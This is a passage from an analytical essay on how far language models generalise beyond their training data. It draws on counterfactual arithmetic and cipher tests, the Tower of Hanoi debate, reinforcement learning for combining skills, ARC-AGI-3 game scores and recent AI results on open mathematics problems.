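- They can generate new questions from templates. This catches memorised answers, but a model may still have memorised the steps of the solution. The GSM-Symbolic questions have also been public since 2024, so they are no longer a safe control for models like Haiku 4.5.
- They can write fresh questions after a model's training data ends, but these may be in the next model's data.
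- They can keep the questions private, as the makers of GSM1K did with their imitation of GSM8K. Outsiders then can't check the questions for ambiguity or added difficulty.

### Arithmetic in base 9

Some changes alter the answer but barely change the procedure. In base 9, for example, we carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, we add 7 and 2 to get nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100.

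*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested changes like this in 11 tasks. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it got 98 per cent of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 39 per cent in base 9. It usually understood the instruction, since 90 per cent of the time it could name the next number in base 9. It scored 60 per cent in base 8 and 74 per cent in base 16, which are both common in computing, and 57 per cent in base 11. Familiarity therefore seems to have mattered more than closeness to base 10.

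Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's score on base-9 addition to 88 per cent. Fixed rules for base 10 could not have adapted this way, so GPT-4 had learned something about addition that it could transfer. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

In another task, GPT-4 had to judge whether four-move chess openings were legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, its accuracy fell from 88 per cent to 54 per cent, where guessing would have given 50. The altered game is close to Cunningham's example of chmess, and the sceptical version of the rule view predicts this result.

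These results are for a 2023 model, whereas a current one can reason for much longer or write a program that adds in base 9. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested newer models on open-ended questions with altered premises. GPT-5.5 scored 65 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59. The questions were evidently hard, but measuring a drop in performance would require comparing these scores with scores on similar questions with ordinary premises.

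### Rare and common ciphers

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding a shift of 12 is about as hard as decoding a shift of 13, but people on internet forums often use 13 to hide spoilers, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3 per cent with any other shift. This strongly supports Cunningham's prediction that rarity affects models' performance even when difficulty stays the same.

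Training models to reason removed much of this effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1-preview common and rare versions of five tasks, and it did about equally well on both. For example, when forming acronyms, it was right 100 per cent of the time using the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent using the second letters.

Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues also tried harder questions. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent when the hidden message was improbable text to 92 per cent when it was probable text. It also wrote much more reasoning for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones, though its accuracy was nearly the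 same on both. A person would probably take longer over an unfamiliar version too, so the extra reasoning fits both the general-intelligence view and the rule view.

Wording still affects how well some newer models perform, at least when they answer immediately. When Sasaki and colleagues asked small open models to compare lengths and weights, overall accuracy depended on the phrasing of the question and on whether a unit was written "m" or "meter".

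### Would people do better?

Mirzadeh and colleagues say that the results of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the Alice puzzle as easy for adults and arguably for children. Ivanova and colleagues reply that people also miscopy numbers and make arithmetic mistakes. Wu and colleagues think people might do worse under unfamiliar conventions if short of time, but not necessarily if they had time to reason and revise.

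All of this is plausible, but testing it would require giving people the same original and altered questions. Surface features can mislead people too, as they did the readers who misremembered who had kicked whom. If people and models lost accuracy on the same altered questions, the likely cause would be difficulty or ambiguity. If only the models did, that would suggest they had learned to rely on features that people ignore. The test would also need to vary the time limit, because a person who fails at base 9 in five seconds may succeed in a minute.

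### What a pass or a failure establishes

If a model reliably fails altered questions that are clear and no harder than the originals, its success on the originals depends partly on surface features. The model may still have a general procedure. GPT-4 improved greatly at base-9 arithmetic after seeing examples, and Leela's chess network sometimes found the winning move but played another.

A pass shows only that the model can handle the kinds of change tested. A model using the 500 heuristics for adding numbers below 100 would pass any test that kept to that range. The number of questions also limits what a pass can show. If a model correctly answered all 117 questions that contain truly irrelevant facts, its failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

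## Whether learned pieces combine and extend to longer problems

Researchers can test a model more severely by making a problem longer, or by joining two problems into one, than by changing the names in it. Changing the names leaves the difficulty the same, while the other changes increase it by an amount that researchers can estimate.

Column addition works at any length because it repeats the same steps, whereas the 500 heuristics stop working at 100. Local rules also may not combine, because a rule that answers one kind of question may not accept another rule's result as input. The sceptical version of the rule view therefore predicts that a model will fail on unfamiliar combinations even if it can do every part. The ambitious version predicts that some chains of rules will work and others will fail. The algorithm view predicts that the model will succeed, apart from occasional slips.

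### How errors compound

Errors compound over long problems, as they do in Cunningham's long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time solves only about 37 per cent of 100-step problems if its errors are independent. Failure on long problems therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the right procedure. People who understand long multiplication would also make mistakes with hundred-digit numbers.

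If a model makes errors at a constant rate per step, its success rate falls gradually as problems get longer. A model that solves 90 per cent of 10-step problems should solve 81 per cent of 20-step problems. A drop from nearly perfect to nearly zero when problems get slightly longer must have another cause.

Recovering from mistakes also matters. Let ε be the chance of a slip at each step, and c the chance that a wrong intermediate result becomes right again at the next step. The chance sₙ of being right after n steps is then

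sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

which approaches c / (c + ε) as n grows. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, used this kind of argument to prove that accuracy on long problems decays exponentially towards a low level. They assumed that c is tiny, because a wrong result rarely leads to the right one by luck. That is reasonable for a model that never checks its work. If ε is 1 per cent but checking raises c to 9 per cent, accuracy levels off at 90 per cent, however long the problem is.

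Checking can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on generated mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. In about 38 per cent of the wrong answers to the easiest problems, the model had found the right answer and then changed it.

### Multiplying larger numbers

In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time. To see whether more training would help, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It then solved new problems of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step of the working. They also trained it far beyond the point where its accuracy levelled off, at a cost of about $50,000, but didn't see the delayed jump that occurred in the small networks trained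 on modular addition.

This failure apparently arose because GPT-3 had learned methods tied to particular problem sizes. Compounding errors can't explain it. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If a model got 99 per cent of the smaller problems right, the same error rate per step would leave it about 98 per cent right on the larger ones.

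The researchers also found that the partial calculations needed for a problem had appeared more often in training when the model solved it than when it failed. They concluded that models match familiar sub-problems instead of reasoning systematically. The finding is only a correlation, and common sub-problems may also be easier. The model's written working is stronger evidence. The model got some four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems right, although its training included none of that size. In 82.3 per cent of those correct answers, the working contained at least one mistake, so the model can't have derived them by following its written steps.

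Both models are now outdated, and neither was trained to reason at length. But GPT-3 saw many examples of a task that a short procedure can solve and still did not learn the procedure, which counts against a strong form of the algorithm view.

### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found another well-known failure, in which language models trained on "A is B" do not learn "B is A". The models were trained on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). When a prompt gave the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word. We would expect this from a conditional rule that favours the description when given the name.

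However, the failure depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports accuracy of about 80 per cent on one such test for GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, and zero for Llama, which learns by predicting the next token. Further training with a different method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also greatly improved performance by training models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

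So networks can store facts in a form they can use in both directions, but ordinary next-token training doesn't reliably produce it. Training on reversed text also solves the problem by supplying the missing direction, but a model with a general rule for reversing such statements would not need the reversed text.

### Shortcuts for step-by-step machines

Some failures on longer problems come from the limited number of steps in one pass. For example, if each press of a switch changes a light between on and off, we can find its state after many presses by following it press by press, or by counting the presses and checking whether the total is even. A transformer can do something like counting, because it can process all the presses in parallel.

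*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that, for a very wide range of step-by-step machines, a few layers can replace a much longer series of steps. It also finds that networks learn these shortcuts in training. According to Dziri and colleagues, the learned shortcuts generalise poorly beyond the training distribution. For example, a network that has learned which totals up to 40 are even may have no rule for 41.

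A shortcut of this kind can be exactly right at every length in training, so perfect scores at those lengths don't show that a model follows the machine step by step. A model can instead solve the problem by writing down each state, which let the small transformers that tracked an object's rotations answer correctly at every length tested.

### Written reasoning on new combinations

Writing out intermediate steps doesn't guarantee that a model will succeed on new combinations. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

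Two operations can form four different two-step sequences if an operation can be repeated. Models trained on three of these sequences solved new examples of those three perfectly. On the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, they got the whole solution right 0.01 per cent of the time, writing correct steps but giving wrong final answers. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to return to four.

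The researchers conclude that written reasoning is a "mirage" outside the training distribution, and support this with a theorem:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here R is the average error, B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how much the test and training distributions differ, from 0 to 1. The theorem only sets an upper limit on the error. If the test lengths never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the theorem is consistent with any error, including zero. The same limit would apply to someone who learned column addition on six-digit numbers and then correctly added twelve-digit ones.

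The experiments are good evidence that models can learn to write plausible steps without learning a procedure that the answer depends on. But the narrow training data had no examples showing that operations could combine freely or that lengths could vary. Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends after further training on the same kind of data, though this doesn't show how they combine skills learned from much more varied text. When new combinations made up only about 0.015 per cent of the training data, the models quickly learned to handle them. There were too few of these examples for the models to store the answers one by one, so they must have been able to reuse much of what they had already learned.

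### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), started the best-known debate about long problems. It tested models from early 2025 on puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

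The Tower of Hanoi has a short general solution for n disks, which is to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. The models had to list all 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but from eight disks on, almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were right. The other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

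Critics objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. The limit of 64,000 tokens left fewer than two tokens per move for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. In another puzzle, River Crossing, six or more pairs of people could not all cross safely in a three-person boat. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) added that a long solution is not necessarily a difficult one, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to determine. It also reported a preliminary test in which several models wrote programs to solve the 15-disk puzzle, with very high accuracy and fewer than 5,000 tokens.

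Shojaee and colleagues then removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that the Hanoi failures began at seven or eight disks, well within the output limit, and that models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. They also argued that letting models answer with programs would defeat the purpose of the test, because the models had probably seen the standard solution in training.

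They also pointed out that the first mistake usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so moves with ten. This shows that the models did not simply run out of space, but it doesn't rule out that a small chance of error on each move added up. If that chance is 2 per cent, the first mistake comes at move 50 on average, however long the full solution is.

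The scores are better evidence against a steady slip rate. Even 95 per cent success with five disks implies a slip rate of less than 0.2 per cent per move, which should still give about 65 per cent success with eight. The models did far worse, so they must have made more mistakes per move as the puzzle grew. Shojaee and colleagues also removed random choice from DeepSeek-R1's output by having it always choose its most probable token, and it still failed at eight disks. This suggests that unlucky token choices were not the main cause.

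A likelier cause is that the model loses track of where the disks are. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example with seven disks from a small model, Qwen3-4B. The first 22 moves were correct, but the model then tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. Its output continued with illegal moves and ended at move 63 with a statement that the puzzle was finished, although solving it takes at least 127 moves. A model that lists only moves has to work out where the disks are from all the earlier moves, and this gets harder as the list grows.

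Both sides were therefore partly right, because the models could state a general procedure but could not carry it out reliably in text. The procedure is well known, so the programs they wrote don't show that they could have invented it. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the number of disks at which the older models failed doesn't show the limits of current ones. A current model that can run programs also doesn't need to list the moves itself.

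### Teaching models to combine skills

If models don't combine skills by themselves, they may learn to do so with suitable training. Much of the recent work compares supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own solutions and training rewards the correct ones.

The first results were discouraging. Sun, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion weights on pairs of individual skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. They tested it on problems that needed both, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The model usually improved a great deal on the individual skills, in one case by nearly 70 percentage points, but improved little or not at all on the combined problems. The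 researchers had excluded problems that the model could solve by applying one skill after the other, so it may have failed some of the rest because they required a new idea, not because it couldn't chain skills together.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 operations on strings, such as removing repeated letters, under meaningless names like "func_16". After reinforcement learning on single operations, the model got about 90 per cent of them right. If errors on single operations were its only problem, it should have got about 81 per cent of two-operation problems right, but it got less than 25 per cent. These problems are short, so the model was clearly missing a way to combine the operations.

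Reinforcement learning on two-operation problems largely gave the model the ability to combine operations. Accuracy on such problems rose to 64 per cent, even though the test used operations left out of this stage of training. Accuracy also rose from 5 to about 30 per cent on three-operation problems, which the model had not been trained on, and from 1 to 15 per cent on four-operation problems. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-operation problems never raised accuracy on three-operation problems above 2.6 per cent.

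If slips were the only cause of failure, the 64 per cent score would imply 51 per cent on three operations and 41 per cent on four. The model did worse, but some operations lengthen the string, which makes later steps harder. Most remaining failures were mistakes within a single operation, whereas before this training the model had often ignored one of the operations.

The ability also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on combined string operations raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17 to 35 per cent, provided the model had already learned basic Countdown skills. Fixed rules about particular pairs of string operations could not have caused this improvement.

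Yuan and colleagues suggest that *OMEGA* found so little improvement because its training never rewarded combining skills. Later work supports this explanation. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to insert and delete items in data structures. Training on sequences of operations also improved performance on single operations, but the reverse helped little. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent in a model with 4 billion weights and from 58 to 78 per cent in one with 30 billion.

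Reinforcement learning still needs some successes to reward. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly on strings with four operations stayed below 3 per cent accuracy. Supervised training on combined examples first brought accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates anything new. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Reinforcement learning then taught it to choose the better method for each puzzle, and its accuracy on puzzles longer than those in its earlier training rose to at least 95 per cent. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent and did not discover the other.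 By contrast, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that a model learned to merge several simplifying steps into one reusable step. On a logic-circuit task, the trained model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before the training.

These results are compatible if reinforcement learning can combine existing parts into new procedures but rarely supplies a missing part. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) fits this pattern. Its model learned to program simulations of moving objects and could combine the skills it had learned without further training, but its score stayed near zero on kinds of motion that needed a new approach.

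How well a model combines learned operations can depend on the structure of the problem. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that a model trained on the arithmetic game Countdown could use more numbers than it had in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. But it learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak on those nested to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). A fully general procedure for combining operations should not have this weakness, though such expressions may be harder to plan because the model writes from left to right.

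Format and training method also affect how well models handle longer problems. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Cho and co-authors (2024) in which transformers extended arithmetic to longer numbers when position labels in the text reflected the structure of the task. Such labels can mark which digits belong in the same column, so the network doesn't have to work this out for each length. He, Li and colleagues trained models on short problems and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy fell sharply in models given supervised training on step-by-step solutions, but fell less in models trained with reinforcement learning.

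### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter can investigate why a model fails on a long problem by giving it a correct intermediate state and asking only for the next step. For example, the model could be shown a position from the middle of an eight-disk puzzle and asked for one move. If it nearly always chooses correctly, it has the rule for each step, and it fails on the full puzzle because it makes occasional mistakes in applying the rule or loses track of the position. The experimenter can then separate these two causes by having the model write out the position after every move, which should help only if it was losing track.

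If the model fails even on single steps from long problems, its rules probably apply only to familiar sizes. This is the most likely explanation for GPT-3's failure on larger multiplications, though no one tested it this way. An experimenter can test whether the model lacks a way to combine skills by keeping the problem short and comparing the model's accuracy on the whole problem with the product of its accuracies on the parts, as in the comparison of 81 and 25 per cent.

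A model may also fail because it stops following a procedure it could carry out, and its written working can reveal this. Sun, Hu and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on a problem about grids of numbers that has a standard step-by-step solution. As the grids grew, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65 to below 40 per cent and the share spent on guesses rose, although its calculations became more accurate. Training that rewarded complete calculations might have prevented this shift, but better arithmetic would not have.

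This kind of check depends on visible reasoning, so it would reveal little about a model that solved hard problems without writing out its steps.

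## Performance on unfamiliar games and unsolved mathematics

No model can have memorised the answer to a question that no one has answered. New games and unsolved mathematical problems are therefore a stricter test of generalisation than reworded school mathematics, since the training data may contain close copies of a school question. Parts of the solution may still be familiar, because a new game can involve mazes and moving blocks, as thousands of old ones do, and a new proof usually relies on known theorems. Success on a new problem shows that the model did not look up a stored answer, but whether it also shows that the model has more than a collection of narrow rules depends on how new the parts were and how the model combined them.

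### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models made little progress for years. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power.

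A harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24 per cent in that year's competition, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November 2026. Training aimed at the puzzles may explain part of this rise. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning behind the correct ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the design paper for ARC Prize's next test, describes a sign that Google's Gemini 3 had seen a lot of ARC data. The puzzles use numbers for colours, and the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour.

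ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games, of which only 25 are public. Each game uses a 64 × 64 grid, and the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

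A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

score = (h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is a typical number for people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent, and the test stops it once it has used five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score about 7 per cent. In March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent.

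ARC Prize's claim that people can solve all the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### Local effects without a general rule

In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two leading models playing, along with their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but failed to turn this into a rule they could plan with. In one game, the player had to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth action, Opus had noticed that one key turned the container and another applied the paint, but it never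 combined the two observations.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted actions on moves that made sense only in those games. A model could complete a level without working out its rules. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, although it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter there, but the second level depended on the real rule, and Opus never recovered.

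This is close to what the sceptical version of the rule view predicts. The models had learned conditional rules about single keys but couldn't chain them, and they used the nearest familiar pattern instead.

However, the test software caused some of the failures. OpenAI found that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI ran the public games with the reasoning kept and older messages summarised, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

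Chollet thought this was a fair way to run the test. He accepts general settings that are available to every user, but not software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference matters because the people who build such software supply part of the strategy, which may not carry over to other games. The design paper reports that software built for the games by outside researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at zero on another.

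### Astra's symbolic notes

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own system for keeping and summarising the model's reasoning. Other leading models show similar gaps. The standard scores for the three later models in this table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that ARC Prize published on 4 December.

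| Model | Standard software, % | Best score on ARC Prize's leaderboard, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.95 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100 |

Several smaller and open models still score below 10 per cent on the games, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8 per cent, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8 and Inkling 2 Small at 2.6. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 per cent on the static ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so skill at the puzzles does not guarantee skill at the games.

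ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning-effort setting with OpenAI's system, but between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard software. Memory probably explains most of the gap. The standard test therefore measures how well a model chooses what to write down, as well as how well it learns. Human players don't forget their plans after every move, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize still wants future systems to manage without such help, and now publishes both scores.

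Under the standard software, anyone can read the notes that a model carries forward. Astra developed its own shorthand for each game. The note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced. Another note listed changes to two mechanisms in the order Astra planned to make them, and others matched each operation to the coordinates of its control. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened.

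The spring models lacked notes like these. Marcus has long argued that reliable intelligence needs variables that a system keeps up to date, and Astra's notes contain them, though in text rather than in its weights. A rule written in terms of positions and directions applies to any state of the game, so Astra had in effect worked out a procedure for a task it had not met before. Astra may not have used that procedure to choose its moves, since Opus had completed a level with a false theory. But later levels are harder to complete with a false theory, and Astra completed nearly all of them. A direct test would be to change one rule in the notes and see whether Astra's next moves follow the altered rule.

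Astra also needed little experience of each game. With OpenAI's system, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here for longer. Blind trial and error is unlikely to explain this result, because every failed attempt uses up actions. However, the action count excludes the thinking between actions, which was expensive. The run cost over $300 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

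Open models can do much better with suitable software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open Qwen model. The agent tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.6 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, and Frieder found that no single component explained its success. Faisal reports that the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.6 per cent. According to ARC Prize, the Tufa Labs team had said at an earlier stage that hand-made tools hurt performance. Frieder's agent was designed for this benchmark, so its designer deserves some of the credit, but the agent's weights were not trained on the test games.

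Developers may also have trained the leading models on invented games like these, and outsiders have no good way to check. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on the public set alone would not be enough to do well on them. If a developer used thousands of similar games, the model may have learned how to work out games of this type. That would still be generalisation to new rules, but it would be weaker evidence that the same model could work out an unfamiliar job or science. ARC Prize similarly cautions that Astra's score does not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real-world problems often lack.

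### Unsolved problems in mathematics

In August 2026, AI's greatest successes in mathematics were still solutions to problems that Paul Erdős posed in the twentieth century, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. They cover most broad areas of mathematics, so AI's success seems not to depend on Erdős's problems happening to suit it, as one could reasonably have suspected before. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the results fully solve the problem and another 27 per cent solve special cases. Only 21 per cent are counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many cases.

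Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. As stated in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), it is that the number of primes up to n never differs by much more than √n from what we would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x. Up to a million, for example, we would expect about 78,630 primes and there are 78,498, a difference of about 130, while √n is 1,000.

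The proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has confirmed it is correct. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution around 2035.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put these results in proportion by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Because the ranking depends on what mathematicians write about, no one could have chosen the list to flatter AI. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI does not seem to have a special advantage in finding them.

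### Known parts and new combinations

Much of the new mathematics combines known ideas. Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, which proves a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a solution repeats, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof instead uses long chains of an existing construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested how long the chains should be.

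The mathematician Roman Sauer gives another example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used this trick in solutions to two problems that Sauer says could hardly be further apart. Sauer remarks that mathematicians, too, have only a few tricks that they apply again and again.

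The ambitious version of the rule view predicts this result, and the algorithm view fits it about equally well. The sceptical version has much more difficulty explaining it. On Cunningham's theory, a model succeeds only at tasks sufficiently similar to those in its training data. Specialists had known Stepanov's argument for decades without finding a way to get from it to the Riemann hypothesis. If a defender of the theory counts the two as sufficiently similar, it is hard to see what the theory rules out.

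These problems are in one respect a poor test of Cunningham's theory, because the most discussed ones also have the largest literatures. The parts of a solution may therefore be unusually common in the training data even though the solution is new. A better test would compare how models perform on problems of similar difficulty in heavily studied and neglected fields. If they did much worse in the neglected fields, rarity in the training data would still affect performance.

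### Search, guidance and checkable answers

Heavy search does not explain the October results well. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. Leech and colleagues put the average computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Blind search could not find such proofs at that price, because a proof with 50 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10⁵⁰ possible paths. The model must therefore have been very good at judging which steps were promising. That judgement might consist of many learned heuristics, as a chess player's intuition might, or of something more general.

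The model's ability was also uneven. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and more than nine in ten produced no result worth publishing. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof. A checker such as Lean can then pick it out, where someone would otherwise have to find it among 300 plausible arguments.

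Human guidance mattered more for the Riemann hypothesis. By Alpöge's account, he set the direction, which was to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and identified the right place to apply them. Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is therefore evidence of what a leading mathematician and a model can do together. The October results needed much less guidance, so they are better evidence of what models can do alone.

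A more serious limit on what we can conclude is that mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning. The design paper for ARC-AGI-3 argued in April 2026 that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and if something can check their answers exactly. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. The results on the games are harder to explain this way. The games show the player when a level is complete, but their designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. If the paper is right, Astra should have done badly on them unless its training had included similar games.

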